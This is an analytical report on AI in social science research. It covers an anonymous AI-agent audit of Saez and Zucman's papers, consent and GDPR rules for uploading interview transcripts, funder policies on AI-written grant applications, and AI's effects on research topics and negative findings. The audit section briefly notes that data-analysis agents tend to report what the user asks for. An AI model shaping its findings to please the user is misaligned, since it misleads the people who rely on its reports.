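The website *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* presents an AI audit of 138 papers linked to the two economists, who are known for their estimates of inequality and their proposals to tax wealth. They wrote many of the papers with others. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) publicised the website on 28 October in a blog post with the same title, thanked an anonymous reader for the work and called for "a radical revaluation" of the research. Nobody has publicly identified the website's author.

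According to the site's two-paragraph description of its method, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra audited each paper separately. They recomputed the main numbers from the economists' files and, where possible, from original sources such as tax statistics. They also checked whether cited works supported the claims. A third agent then tried to refute each alleged problem, dropped those it refuted, looked for others and graded the rest as major, moderate or minor.

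The site lists 2,035 problems, of which 147 are "serious enough to change a headline number". Among the major and moderate problems with a clear direction, 703 overstated a paper's claim and 19 understated it, which gives the site's figure of 97%. The site also states that 69% of papers have "at least one", which seems to refer to serious problems, but EconoTimes' *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026) applies the figure to problems of any kind.

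Readers can check the site's entry on a British wealth tax. In a July 2026 working paper, Tippet and Zucman propose that households worth more than £100 million pay at least 2% of their wealth each year, with the income tax they already pay counting toward that minimum. They estimate that this would raise £10.41 billion, assuming that all these households now pay 0.2% of their wealth in income tax. According to the audit, a study that the paper cites puts the figure at 1.2% for those worth between £100 million and £1 billion. A household with £500 million would owe an extra £9 million if it now pays 0.2%, but £4 million if it now pays 1.2%. Using the cited study's rates, the audit estimates total revenue of £8.01 billion.

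One entry of a different kind criticises a paper for assuming that shareholders bear the whole corporate tax, when government agencies assign part of it to workers and other investors. The choice changes the result, but economists argue about such assumptions, and calling this one an error prejudges the argument. Another entry states only that the agents couldn't rebuild a paper's numbers from the public files, which happened regularly with sound papers in Kohler's test. The total of 2,035 counts all these kinds of entry together.

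Zucman called the publicity a hit job and Cowen a "merchant of doubt", a term for people who manufacture controversy about settled science. He added that researchers around the world had scrutinised the work for years, and that its code and data were public. Kelkar (2026) points out in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that the site shares neither the audit's data nor its code, so nobody can check the audit. Kelkar works at the same university as Saez and Zucman. EconoTimes adds that the site cites no independent review of its findings.

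The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., whom Kelkar quotes, welcomes the wider trend. He expects a "replication revolution" because AI has made published research so easy to check, and he has used Claude to update a paper from 1999. But he thinks that "replications must also be replicable", and that the anonymous audit can be ignored because it doesn't meet this standard. Kelkar is more pessimistic. AI checks could help when authors and checkers cooperate, but Kelkar expects an endless exchange of papers and rebuttals when they are adversaries.

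### What an audit has to publish

Ignoring the audit altogether seems too strict, because a reader can check its wealth tax entry with the two papers and a calculator. But nobody can evaluate the audit's totals without more information.

| What the auditor should publish | What it lets a reader find out |
|---|---|
| Prompts, models and settings | Whether the agents were looking for errors in one direction |
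| The script and log behind each recomputed number | Whether the recalculation is right |
| Problems that only one agent found, and those the third agent dropped | How reliable the agents are |
| A random sample of findings checked by experts | How many of the 2,035 are wrong |
| The same audit of comparable papers by others | Whether the totals are unusual |
| Replies from the papers' authors, and earlier versions of the audit | What the auditor has corrected |
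| The auditor's name and interests, or a reason for anonymity | Who gains from the result |

The prompt matters because agents that analyse data tend to report what the user asks for. The grading rule may also matter. According to the site, the third agent graded problems by how far they undermine a paper's headline claim. A mistake that makes the claim too weak doesn't undermine it, so the agent may have graded such mistakes as minor, and the 97% excludes minor problems. The imbalance could also be real. Publishing the minor problems, sorted by whether they make the claim too strong or too weak, would help to settle this.

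The audit's error rate is the easiest gap to fill. If the agents were wrong as often as the AI reviewer in King and Worthington's accuracy check, about 110 of the 2,035 findings would be false. That reviewer was an older model with a different task, so the real figure could be much higher or lower. Experts could estimate it by checking a random sample of 150 findings, whereas checking all of them at an hour each would take one person more than a year. If 15 of the 150 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, and the true rate would probably be between 6% and 16%.

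Running the agents on comparison papers would take more computing but almost no extra human work. The total for Saez and Zucman would look ordinary if the same agents, with the same prompt, found 15 problems per paper in studies by economists who reach opposite conclusions about inequality. Planting known errors in a few papers would also show how many the agents miss.

An auditor who sends findings to the authors before publishing gives them a chance to point out mistakes, such as a misread table. A journal could do the same by auditing accepted papers before publication and letting authors respond privately. Without waiting for an outside audit, the immigration team can have AI agents from two companies audit its data and scripts, correct the errors they find, and archive the complete audit with the paper, including the complaints it rejected and why.

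## Ethics approval, data protection, funding rules and access to models

An AI audit requires the data behind a paper, and the immigration team may have no right to send all of its data to an AI company. The most sensitive data are 40 interviews, about 60 hours of recordings, that the ethnographer conducted with long-term residents, local officials and asylum seekers. The ethnographer works at a European university and one co-author at an American one. They want to use a commercial model to search the transcripts for passages that contradict their interpretation. Several offices have to agree first, and each applies its own rules.

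| Who decides | Main question | What can hold the project up |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | Did participants agree to this, and could it harm them? | A consent form that promised only the team would see the transcripts |
| Data protection and IT offices | Does the university have a contract with the company and a legal basis for using the data? | No contract, or one that excludes sensitive data |
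| Archive, if the data come from one | Does uploading the data count as passing them on? | Written permission, or a ban |
| Funder | How much of the proposal did a model write? | Rules that differ between funders |

### The ethics board and the consent form

In the United States, the Common Rule requires ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs), to oversee federally supported research on people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). In Europe, national law and university rules determine which studies need review.

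An institutional review board (IRB) may worry that generative AI shows participants' answers to a company outside the study, that someone may identify a participant, and that the company may train its models on the answers. Frostburg State University's *Generative AI Use Policy* describes these concerns. Researchers at Frostburg, a public university in Maryland, may analyse answers with generative AI only in ways the IRB has approved, which normally means removing identifying details first.

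The ethnographer's consent form promised that only the research team would read the transcripts, so uploading them would break that promise. The team could ask the board to approve a change and then contact all 40 people again. If 30 replied and 26 agreed, the model would search 65% of the interviews. Asylum seekers who have since moved away would probably be missing more often than residents, so a search for contradictory evidence would leave out some of the people most likely to provide it.

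The alternative is to run an open-weight model on the university's own server. This probably keeps the promise, but the ethics board should still decide, because some participants may object to any machine analysis of their words.

For new interviews, the team can explain the plan in advance:

> We will record and transcribe our conversation and remove your name and other details that could identify you. We would then like to search the text with an AI service run by [company]. Our university's contract forbids the company to keep the text or train its models on it. If you don't agree to this, you can still take part, and only the research team will work with your interview. If you agree now, you can change your mind at any time, and we will stop using the service on your interview, but we cannot undo searches we have already made.

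The form should cover transcription too, because video-call software may send the audio to a company before analysis begins. An interviewee may also be running an AI note-taker. The European Commission's non-binding *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), now in their third version, recommend that researchers discuss such tools with the people they deal with.

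### Whether simulated participants count as human subjects

The Common Rule protects human subjects. SACHRP, the US health department's advisory committee on research ethics, quotes the rule's definition in its advice on AI: a human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator" obtains information. The researcher must either interact with that person or use private information that identifies them. An invented resident described in a prompt is not a living individual, so on this wording a study of 1,500 simulated residents needs no IRB approval.

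Digital twins are harder to classify. If the team builds a twin from the shopkeeper's identifiable transcript, the shopkeeper is a human subject and should have agreed to it. If another researcher builds a twin from an archived, de-identified transcript, the shopkeeper no longer counts as a human subject. That researcher could then ask the twin about abortion or religion, although the shopkeeper agreed to talk only about the reception centre.

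Another gap is that the Common Rule covers only living people. If the shopkeeper dies, it no longer protects them, even if the researcher knows their name. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not cover the dead either, although member states can pass their own rules. A consent form can close both gaps by stating whether anyone may build a twin and what they may ask it. SACHRP concluded more generally, in a letter published by HHS (2022), the health department, that much AI research complies with the Common Rule without necessarily giving participants adequate protection.

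### Personal data under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a company that handles the data on its behalf. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, explained how this applies to research in a consultation draft, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The controller is normally the university, and the researcher acts under its authority. An ethnographer therefore can't settle data protection arrangements with a company by accepting its terms on a website.

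A company may act as processor only under an agreement that binds it to the university's instructions. If it goes beyond them by using the transcripts for its own purposes, such as training a model, it infringes the GDPR and becomes a controller itself. If it processes the data outside the EU, the university also needs a legal basis for the transfer.

Agreeing to take part in a study is separate from the legal basis for using personal data. In a study of asylum seekers, the ethics board may therefore require consent while the data protection officer advises against using it as the legal basis. The EDPB tells controllers not to rely on consent if they doubt that people in a weak position can choose freely. The university can instead rely on its public task as a research institution and still ask every participant for permission. The EDPB treats such permission as an additional safeguard, and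 a university that promises to ask must respect the answers.

Interviews about immigration also reveal religion, ethnic origin and political opinions, which the GDPR protects more strictly. To use these details, the university needs a law that allows it, explicit consent, or evidence that the person clearly made the information public. National laws differ, so two European partners may need different arrangements for the same interviews.

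The EDPB wants researchers to use anonymous data where they can. Where they can't, they should pseudonymise the data by replacing identifying details with codes and storing the key separately. They should use material that directly identifies people only as a last resort. Pseudonymised transcripts are still personal data for anyone who can reasonably link them to a person, and researchers must not tell participants that such data are anonymous.

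Life stories are usually harder to anonymise than survey answers. In a town with 300 refugees, "a pharmacist from Aleppo with twin daughters" may describe only one person, even without a name. Removing the job, the city and the daughters protects that person but may also remove the reason for quoting them. A commercial model could find such details quickly, but researchers would first have to send it the identifiable text. They should therefore use a local model for this step and have a person check the result.

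Broad consent can cover new uses of older interviews if its stated purpose is specific enough. The EDPB considers "scientific research" too vague but accepts a field such as sociological research on crime. If participants agreed in 2019 to sociological research on migration, searching their interviews with a model for such research in 2026 serves the same purpose, so the new tool alone does not seem to require new consent. The university still needs a contract with the company that provides the model. It should consider whether participants would reasonably expect this use, and tell them about it. If the processing is likely to put people at high risk, the university also needs an impact assessment, which can take time.

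### Archived data and the agents that read them

Archives often restrict what researchers may do with data that other people collected. Users of ICPSR, a large social science archive at the University of Michigan, must not redistribute its data, and ICPSR considers it redistribution to give data to a company that keeps them. ICPSR (2024) sorts models into three types.

| Type of model | Public-use data | Restricted data |
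|---|---|---|
| 1. The provider keeps users' data | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2. An institution licenses the model, and the contract forbids keeping data | With ICPSR's permission | Forbidden |
| 3. Type 2, but cut off from the internet | With ICPSR's permission | With permission, if the data security plan allows it |

Open-weight models fit this classification poorly. ICPSR gives Llama as an example of Type 1, although a downloaded copy on an isolated computer is as safe as Type 3. But Type 3 requires an institutional licence, which a downloaded model may not have, so a researcher using one should ask ICPSR before starting. ICPSR's data enclaves, where researchers analyse some of its restricted data without taking a copy, had no language models when ICPSR approved the policy.

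Rules also differ between datasets in the same archive. The National Social Life, Health, and Aging Project (NSHAP) is a survey of older Americans. Its *AI Policy Statement* (2026) bans uploads to public models and names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Indiana University gives its staff a managed version of ChatGPT, which IU Research Data Commons' *What to Know about Using Third-Party Large Language Models* (2025) discusses as a possible research tool. A researcher there could follow the university's rules and still breach the survey's. The product's name doesn't determine which rule applies, because a company can offer one version that keeps data and another that doesn't. NSHAP deals separately with requests to use licensed models on its public-use data.

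Coding agents make it easy to break these rules by accident. Any rows that a commercial agent prints to inspect the data go to the company's servers, so a researcher who asks only for a script may upload part of a restricted file. The team can avoid this by testing its scripts on invented data and running the finished script on the real data without the agent.

### University contracts and personal accounts

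A university contract usually covers particular services and particular kinds of data. The University of Michigan's *Artificial Intelligence and U-M Data* allows staff to put sensitive data into an AI service, including AI features inside other companies' software, only if a contract permits it. Michigan State University tells users to assume that they may put only public data into a tool if the university has no formal agreement for it. An ethnographer therefore has to check that the contract covers confidential interviews with identifiable people, even if the university provides the chatbot.

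Researchers may not have the right to share their data. Indiana University treats all research data produced there as its property unless an agreement assigns ownership elsewhere. A doctoral student who uploads interviews to an AI model through a personal account may be breaking the university's rules as well as a promise to participants.

The best evidence of what researchers do in practice comes from Keenan, Smith and Seyfried, in *Generative AI and the social science PhD*. They surveyed 308 doctoral students in the United Kingdom, about half of them in Scotland, between May and November 2025, and held focus groups with 23. Participants generally considered it illegitimate to put research data into AI tools. But one student, who had spent four months labelling interviews by hand and still could not find quotes quickly, uploaded about 60 hours of interviews and said the AI "took an hour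 to analyse them". Keenan and colleagues don't report which service the student used or what the interviewees had agreed to.

That account suggests that people bypass approved tools partly because the forbidden route can save months. Convenience is another reason. One student had received what they called excellent training on the library's systems, but still preferred AI because they could "just drag and drop". Students often named ChatGPT, Claude, NotebookLM and Perplexity, but rarely Copilot or Gemini, even though the last two come with widely used office software. Some of these students may have been using university accounts, since some universities license ChatGPT, but their choices suggest that providing an official tool won't be enough if people prefer another one.

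A ban also does little to help a researcher who has to process 60 hours of recordings before a deadline. The university would probably prevent more uploads by offering an approved service for transcribing and searching confidential interviews, and by telling researchers about it when they apply for ethics approval.

### Applying for a grant

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research in the United Kingdom, sets out its rules in *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*. It has also signed the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, which the group revised in June 2026. In the United States, the main rules for social scientists are in the National Science Foundation's (NSF) *Notice to Research Community* (2023) and, for health-related research, a 2025 policy notice from the National Institutes of Health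 (NIH). The software company thesify summarises the NIH's rule for reviewers.

| Funder | Limit on AI in applications | Disclosure by applicants | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI | No whole application or section without human involvement | Expected for substantive use, but not for translation or polishing | May polish the language of their review, without entering any of the application |
| UK funders' joint statement | Same as UKRI | Any AI output, as best practice | May not enter confidential applications |
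| NIH | No section "substantially developed by AI" | No general disclosure rule in the notice | May not analyse applications or write critiques with AI |
| NSF | Applicants answer for accuracy and authenticity | Encouraged | May not upload proposals to unapproved tools |

UKRI's own policy and the joint statement it signed differ on whether applicants should disclose small uses of AI. If the ethnographer uses a model to translate a draft from German, UKRI's policy requires no disclosure, but the joint statement asks applicants to acknowledge any AI output. The joint statement refers applicants to each funder's policy for specific requirements, so UKRI's rule should prevail for a UKRI grant. An applicant to another signatory, such as Wellcome, should check that funder's policy.

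British and American funders treat AI-drafted text differently. Suppose a model drafts the methods section from the team's notes and a researcher revises it thoroughly. UKRI allows this if the team is open about it. The NIH may decide that AI substantially developed the section, and would then not treat it as the applicants' original idea. The NIH notice, NOT-OD-25-132, doesn't define "substantially". Investigators at the University of California, San Francisco must certify that their final application meets the NIH's standard, according to the university's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. The safest course for a team applying to both funders is to write the text itself and use a model only for comments and corrections.

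The NIH uses detection software to look for AI-written text in applications. If it finds any after making an award, it may suspend or end the grant and refer the case for a misconduct investigation, so applicants should keep dated notes and drafts. UKRI can bar people from applying, even indefinitely, and reclaim unspent money, but only after an inquiry has upheld at least part of a misconduct allegation.

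UKRI and the Commission also differ on consent. UKRI forbids applicants to enter other people's sensitive or personal data into generative AI tools without their formal consent. The Commission's guidelines ask for consent too, but acknowledge that data protection law may allow another legal basis. If the team used a model to shorten a passage from a pilot interview for its application, it would break UKRI's rule unless the interviewee had formally agreed, even if the university could lawfully process the interview as part of its public task.

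### Limits on applications, and AI in assessment

The NIH accepts no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator, with exceptions for training and conference grants. It introduced the limit after some investigators used AI to help them submit more than 40 applications in one round. Each application counts towards the year of the meeting that considers it. According to UCSF, applications due by 7 May 2026 counted towards 2026, and those due from 25 May 2026 to 7 May 2027 count towards 2027. An investigator who submits six in autumn 2026 therefore gets no new allowance in January 2027.

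One of eight measures that UKRI adopted in October 2026 is "demand management" for popular funding calls, in partnership with research organisations. This may mean that universities choose which proposals go forward before UKRI sees them. A new researcher with few allies in the department could lose out at that stage, and the reasons may be harder to challenge than a funder's written decision.

In another of the measures, UKRI will trial AI assessment by having AI judge past applications and comparing the results with the original decisions. The Commission's guidelines rule out any role for generative AI in a funder's assessment of scientific content. Because UKRI's trial uses only past applications, it can test that position without putting anyone's grant at risk. It could also show whether AI separates strong proposals from weak ones, which the narrow range of scores in earlier tests made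 doubtful. However, agreement with past panels would be weak evidence of good judgement if those panels favoured well-known universities.

Funding rules on AI keep changing, as does their terminology. NSF updated its definition of research misconduct to include fabrication, falsification or plagiarism through AI tools, for awards from 8 December 2025, according to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*. In October 2026, NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* announced that federal documents would replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI", with essentially the same definition. Researchers who search American funding rules only for "AI" may therefore miss the newest ones.

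### What the EU AI Act excludes

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research on AI systems before they reach the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

The commercial model the ethnographer wants to use fits neither exemption, because its developer built it for general use and sells it to everyone. Recital 25, in the Act's introduction, confirms that other AI systems remain subject to the rules when researchers use them. In practice this adds little work for the ethnographer, since searching transcripts is not a high-risk use. That would change if a commercial tool inferred interviewees' emotions from their voices, because the Act lists emotion recognition among its high-risk uses.

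A system that the team builds itself may qualify for the exemption and later lose it. For example, the team might develop software solely for its own study to extract key facts from asylum seekers' accounts. If a migration office then used the software to help examine asylum claims, the Act would treat it as high-risk. It is unclear whether the Act's duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine applies to an AI interviewer built on a commercial model, because the interviewer exists only for research but the underlying model does not. The team should tell them anyway, as any ethics board would expect.

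None of these exemptions affects the GDPR. A project can fall outside the AI Act and still need a contract, a legal basis and protection for the interviewees' identities.

### Who can afford the permitted route

Running a model on the transcripts is cheap. Sixty hours of speech at 150 words a minute is 540,000 words, or about 720,000 tokens. If a company charged $3 per million tokens, one pass through the transcripts would cost about $2, and twenty would cost about $43. The larger costs are the computers for a local model, the staff who maintain and secure them, and the lawyers who negotiate contracts. Small universities often can't spread these costs over thousands of researchers, as large ones can.

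The rules on data therefore make access more unequal. A researcher whose university has the right contract can ask ICPSR for permission to analyse a public-use dataset with a commercial model. A colleague at a university without that contract can download the same dataset but is not allowed to use the model on it. The Commission recommends that institutions run their own tools where possible, or rely on trusted partners. Several small universities could then share one secure service, but independent researchers would still need permission to use it.

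AI can also make up for missing support. For *The Ethics of Generative AI in Social-Scientific Research*, Jeon, Park and Kim interviewed 17 junior social scientists in 2023, most of them Koreans with experience of American universities. When asked about ethics, all 17 talked first about inequality. A doctoral student in India had turned to ChatGPT for help with programming because nobody at her institute worked on machine learning. The interviewees disagreed about whether AI narrows or widens such gaps. They came mainly from seminars on computational social science, so the sample probably missed people who could not afford AI tools or did not want them.

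Both outcomes can happen at once. A chatbot gives the student in India programming help that her institute cannot offer. A student at a wealthy university gets the same help, plus a better model, a secure server and a supervisor who can spot a bad answer.

### Training doctoral students

Doctoral students often have to work out the rules alone. In the survey by Keenan and colleagues, 77% had used generative AI for their studies, but only 21% of those users had received guidance or training, and 20% of all respondents had talked openly about it with their supervisors. The students volunteered, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. However, the training figure is close to that in the APPAM survey, where 16% of American policy researchers had learned from a university or employer.

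The silence makes even careful students anxious. One described being "super hyper nervous" about whether they were using AI properly, and others were afraid to raise the subject in case a supervisor judged them. About a quarter of respondents strongly objected to using AI at all. Attitudes showed no clear pattern by discipline or year of study, so a supervisor can't infer a student's view from either.

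Students wanted clear rules before practical training, since training is of limited use if nobody knows which uses of AI are acceptable. They disagreed about whether it should be compulsory. Keenan and colleagues recommend training supervisors as well as students and giving examiners guidance. A student may follow a supervisor's advice for three years and then meet an examiner who considers the same use of AI illegitimate.

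They also recommend including AI in the ethics approval process. This seems their most practical proposal, because students who plan interviews normally need approval before they begin, and supervisors usually have to read the application. The form could ask which services will receive the recordings and transcripts, under which contract, and what participants will be told. The student with 60 hours of interviews would then have had to discuss the upload with a supervisor before the first recording.

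## Effects on social science as a whole and who can govern them

The immigration team can satisfy its ethics board, archive its prompts and correct its estimates, but its paper may still add little if twenty other teams have asked the same model the same question. Some effects of AI appear only across many projects. These effects concern which topics researchers choose, how well they understand their own results, who controls their methods, and whether more papers lead to more knowledge.

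### Topics and the supply of data

The best-known evidence that AI narrows research comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They used software that places papers on similar subjects close together in an abstract space, then measured how much of that space a sample of papers covered. Samples of papers that used AI covered 4.63% less of the space than samples of papers that did not. Scientists used AI most on topics with plentiful data, while a topic's popularity and funding hardly mattered. Those who used AI also published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, which gave them good reason to keep working on topics with plentiful data.

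The study covers 41 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and deliberately leaves out sociology, economics, political science and psychology. Most of the AI it counts is older machine learning. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so their narrower range of topics cannot have narrowed these sciences much overall unless they also drew other scientists away from neglected topics. Hao and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

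*When AI Meets Science* includes the social sciences and covers publications up to 2024. In most fields, the five most popular topics made up a share of AI-based work about 20 percentage points larger than their share of other work. The gap was smaller in education. This concentration doesn't show that a whole discipline has narrowed, because any new method starts where it fits best, and some topics, such as sentiment analysis, consist largely of work with particular tools.

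Studies of whole fields point the other way, though they offer little evidence about social science. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Topics in physics and mathematics stayed as varied as before, and computer science had been converging since long before ChatGPT. Biomedical papers seemed to grow much more alike after 2022, but most of that change disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases found in licences and contributor statements. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022, and papers spread over more topics. Scientists whose prose looked most AI-written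 had already ranged more widely before 2022, so AI tools may not have caused the change.

Uptake varies widely within social science. At one conference on web and social media research, the share of contributions that mention language models or generative AI rose from 14% in 2024 to 33% in 2026, according to *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026). But Desai and colleagues found no paper in the *American Journal of Sociology*, the *American Sociological Review* or the *Annual Review of Sociology* that used a prompted model for measurement. Convergence is therefore most plausible where text is abundant. For example, researchers can collect a million posts about reception centres more easily than evidence of what residents avoid saying in a café.

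### Fluent output and understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI. An Oracle reads the literature, a Surrogate stands in for people or other sources of data, a Quant analyses data, and an Arbiter judges papers. Whichever role AI fills, researchers may mistake the tool's output for their own understanding. For example, a researcher who has read a model's clear explanation of why standard errors should be clustered by town may feel able to defend the method, yet be unable to tell a reviewer what would happen with only five towns. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, describes two related illusions. Researchers may mistake the questions that tools can handle for all the questions worth asking, and may treat a model's output as neutral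 when it reflects the model's engineers and training data.

Their argument was largely conceptual, but later experiments support part of it. WBUR (2026) describes one where people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Those who used AI scored three points higher on average but overestimated their scores by four. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, which seems to describe the same experiment, adds that people who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. The AI scored higher on its own than people did with its help. Weak performers often overrate themselves on such tests, but here strong performers did so by a similar amount.

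Overconfidence also depends on how the tool works. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared three ways of learning with a model. Students who used a standard chatbot felt they understood the material well but learned the least. Those given guided hints learned the most. Explaining the material to their future selves took students more effort but made their estimates of their own understanding the most accurate.

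None of these experiments studied researchers working on their own projects, and specialists may be harder to mislead. But Argyle, Busby and Gubler point out in *AI All The Way Down* that researchers often use AI on subjects outside their expertise, and they think academics trust it more blindly than they trust their students. The learning experiment suggests a simple safeguard. Before submission, each member of the immigration team could explain the main result, and what would overturn it, without notes or AI.

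### Control over methods

Social scientists have long bought tools from companies, and few could inspect the code of their statistical software. But anyone can check a regression because it has a right answer, whereas Argyle, Busby and Gubler note that there is no agreed standard for an adequate AI-written literature review. An old copy of a statistics program also usually keeps working after its maker stops selling it, unlike a model on a company's servers.

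Crockett objects that OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained its models on, and that engineers adjust them to suit the company's goals. Nelson thinks companies choose this opacity largely because they profit from it. If so, individual researchers are unlikely to change much by asking for disclosure. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), models with similar test scores can lead researchers to different scientific conclusions. A university that signs a contract with one provider may therefore pass the tendencies of that provider's models on to many studies.

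Funding also gives companies influence over research. Crockett warns that social scientists increasingly turn to technology firms as public funding shrinks, which encourages them to ask questions that suit the tools and don't embarrass the funder. It is hard to tell how much this has changed research, but the most detailed recent figures on which social scientists use coding agents come from Anthropic, which sells one.

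Open-weight models return some control to researchers, but their developers often publish the parameters without the training data, so outsiders can't inspect what a model learned from. Companies also decide which models to release next.

### More papers and the reasons for writing them

Citations are a poor guide to whether AI improves research. *When AI Meets Science* found that AI-based work was cited more often than other work, but was also more likely to be retracted in every social science and humanities field. The gap was largest in education, at 12.3 retractions per 1,000 publications. Journals sometimes retract papers in large batches, which could explain much of this, but early citations still don't show that a paper is sound. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI scores higher on novelty as well as citations, but that much depends on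 how researchers use AI. Its measures of novelty are also indirect.

The published record may also be losing negative findings. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, searched abstracts in medicine and social science for statements that an effect or difference was absent. The share of abstracts with such a statement had been rising, but it fell after ChatGPT's release. Each of the 26 models tested was also less likely than human authors to propose that an effect was absent, and human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers. AI editing alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because polishing 100,000 older abstracts with a model did not change the share of negative statements. The cause might be larger datasets, which make non-significant results rarer.

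*Organization Science*'s task force compared business schools in the best available test of whether career incentives explain the growth in papers. Gartenberg and colleagues called a school responsive if its output in the journals on the Dallas list rose by more than the median after 2005. The table shows how much more submissions from responsive schools grew after ChatGPT's release than those from their 48 matched counterparts. The method removes fixed differences between schools and any trend they share.

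| AI score of the abstract | Extra submissions per responsive school per month |
|---|---|
| Below 15% | −0.005 |
| 15% to 30% | 0.060 |
| 30% to 70% | 0.032 |
| Above 70% | 0.014 |
| All submissions | 0.101 |

Across 48 schools, the difference in incentives accounts for about five extra papers a month, with a margin of error from one to nine. That is roughly a fifth of the rise in the journal's first submissions, which went from about 97 a month before ChatGPT's release to 121 afterwards. The rest of the rise came from schools outside the comparison and from increases that both groups shared.

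Even that fifth is uncertain. The responsive schools had, by definition, increased their output faster since 2005. If their output was still growing faster in 2022, they would have sent more papers anyway, and some of those papers would now contain AI writing. The result supports the incentive argument but doesn't prove it.

Rejected papers can still be published elsewhere. The task force found that 1.9% of the rejected manuscripts with the highest AI scores had since appeared in a journal, compared with 0.8% of those with the lowest scores. None of those with the highest scores had appeared in a selective journal. The 1.9% is only about eight papers, and many rejected manuscripts are probably still under review.

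### The hopeful case

The tools that help authors write more papers also make papers cheaper to check. Agents can already reproduce many published results, and in one experiment an analysis cost about $3. Even at ten times that price, a journal that publishes 100 articles a year could rerun the analyses in all of them for $3,000, plus the time someone spends examining discrepancies. If the number of papers keeps growing, automated checking may be the tools' most important benefit, because it can reduce reviewers' work.

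Researchers can also use more varied evidence. Gartenberg and colleagues expect AI to make large collections of text, audio, video and images usable, and to reveal connections between fields whose researchers rarely read each other's work. A historian of migration could search local newspapers in ten languages, then have people who read those languages check a sample. *Engineering of Inquiry* is more cautious about the savings, because new problems may partly cancel them. It also argues that researchers have so far mostly used generative AI to improve existing methods. Simulating how people behave in social settings would be more novel, but sociologists, statisticians and computer scientists would need to develop sound methods for it together.

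The evidence on access is mixed. Wealthy countries publish the most AI-based work per person, but *When AI Meets Science* found that such work makes up the largest share of national research output in a belt from Indonesia to Algeria. Sub-Saharan Africa lags behind. In Zheng's study, authors in poorer countries where English is not the main language moved furthest from their earlier work, a result that Chinese authors probably drive. At *Organization Science*, however, writing with AI did little to help newcomers or teams outside the main English-speaking countries in review. AI seems to have done more to expand what these researchers can attempt than to get their work into journals.

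### When findings change what researchers measure

People can learn what social scientists say about them and change in response, a problem known as reflexivity. Language models can speed this up, because they are trained on published research and then used by the people researchers study.

Suppose 30% of residents would blame a reception centre for housing shortages if they had not used a chatbot. Before the survey, 40% of residents, whatever their view, ask a chatbot about the centre, and it repeats the housing explanation common in published studies. If half of the chatbot users who would otherwise have named another concern adopt this explanation, the share giving it in the survey will be 30% + 70% × 0.4 × 0.5, or 44%. That figure is accurate, but the survey can't show how many residents would have given the same answer without the chatbot. The team publishes the figure, and a later model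 may learn from it that housing is the main concern.

Nelson describes a similar loop in recommendation systems, which shape the preferences they appear to record. Bao and colleagues suggest another, in which models rarely encounter negative findings, propose few, and help to produce a literature with even fewer. Their data fit this account but don't prove it. Argyle, Busby and Gubler describe an extreme case in which AI systems choose questions, simulate data, review the results and train on the published papers, so that each stage rests on the output of another.

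Researchers can break the loop by collecting evidence from people at known points. The immigration team could ask respondents whether they had discussed the centre with a chatbot, and compare the towns' responses with surveys from before 2022. Both steps would help the team estimate the chatbot's influence on residents, though neither would remove it.

### Who can act, and with what

| Instrument | Who can use it | Problem it addresses | What it leaves untouched | Main cost | Evidence so far |
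|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Authors, journals | Hidden use of AI | The number of papers | Little time, but a risk of prejudice | No test of whether papers improve |
| Reporting checklist | Associations, journals | Methods that nobody can check | Whether anyone checks them | Some hours per paper | Experts agree on the items, but their effect is unknown |
| Preregistration | Authors, journals | Selective results | Weak questions, and data already open to the team | Less flexibility | Mixed |
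| Submission cap | Journals, preprint servers | Many papers from a few people | Growth spread over many authors | Delays for large teams and students | arXiv submissions rose 4% in the first month |
| Shared public models | Funders, states, universities | Dependence on companies | Poor use of a good model | Computers and staff | Works technically, with no test across a discipline |
| New hiring and promotion rules | Universities | Rewards for volume | Honest mistakes | Time to read, and more room for favouritism | Incentives seem to matter, but nobody has tested new rules |
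| Money for new data and fieldwork | Funders, states | Convergence on topics rich in data | The number of papers | High | Indirect, from the natural sciences |

Disclosure, checklists and preregistration make individual papers easier to judge. Gartenberg and colleagues note that disclosure does not reduce the volume of papers, and they consider bans on AI unrealistic. The evidence on preregistration is mixed. Bao and colleagues think it may have helped reduce the share of abstracts without negative statements before 2022, but the share then rose again. In an experiment with AI agents, a written decision rule helped little when nobody checked that the verdict followed it.

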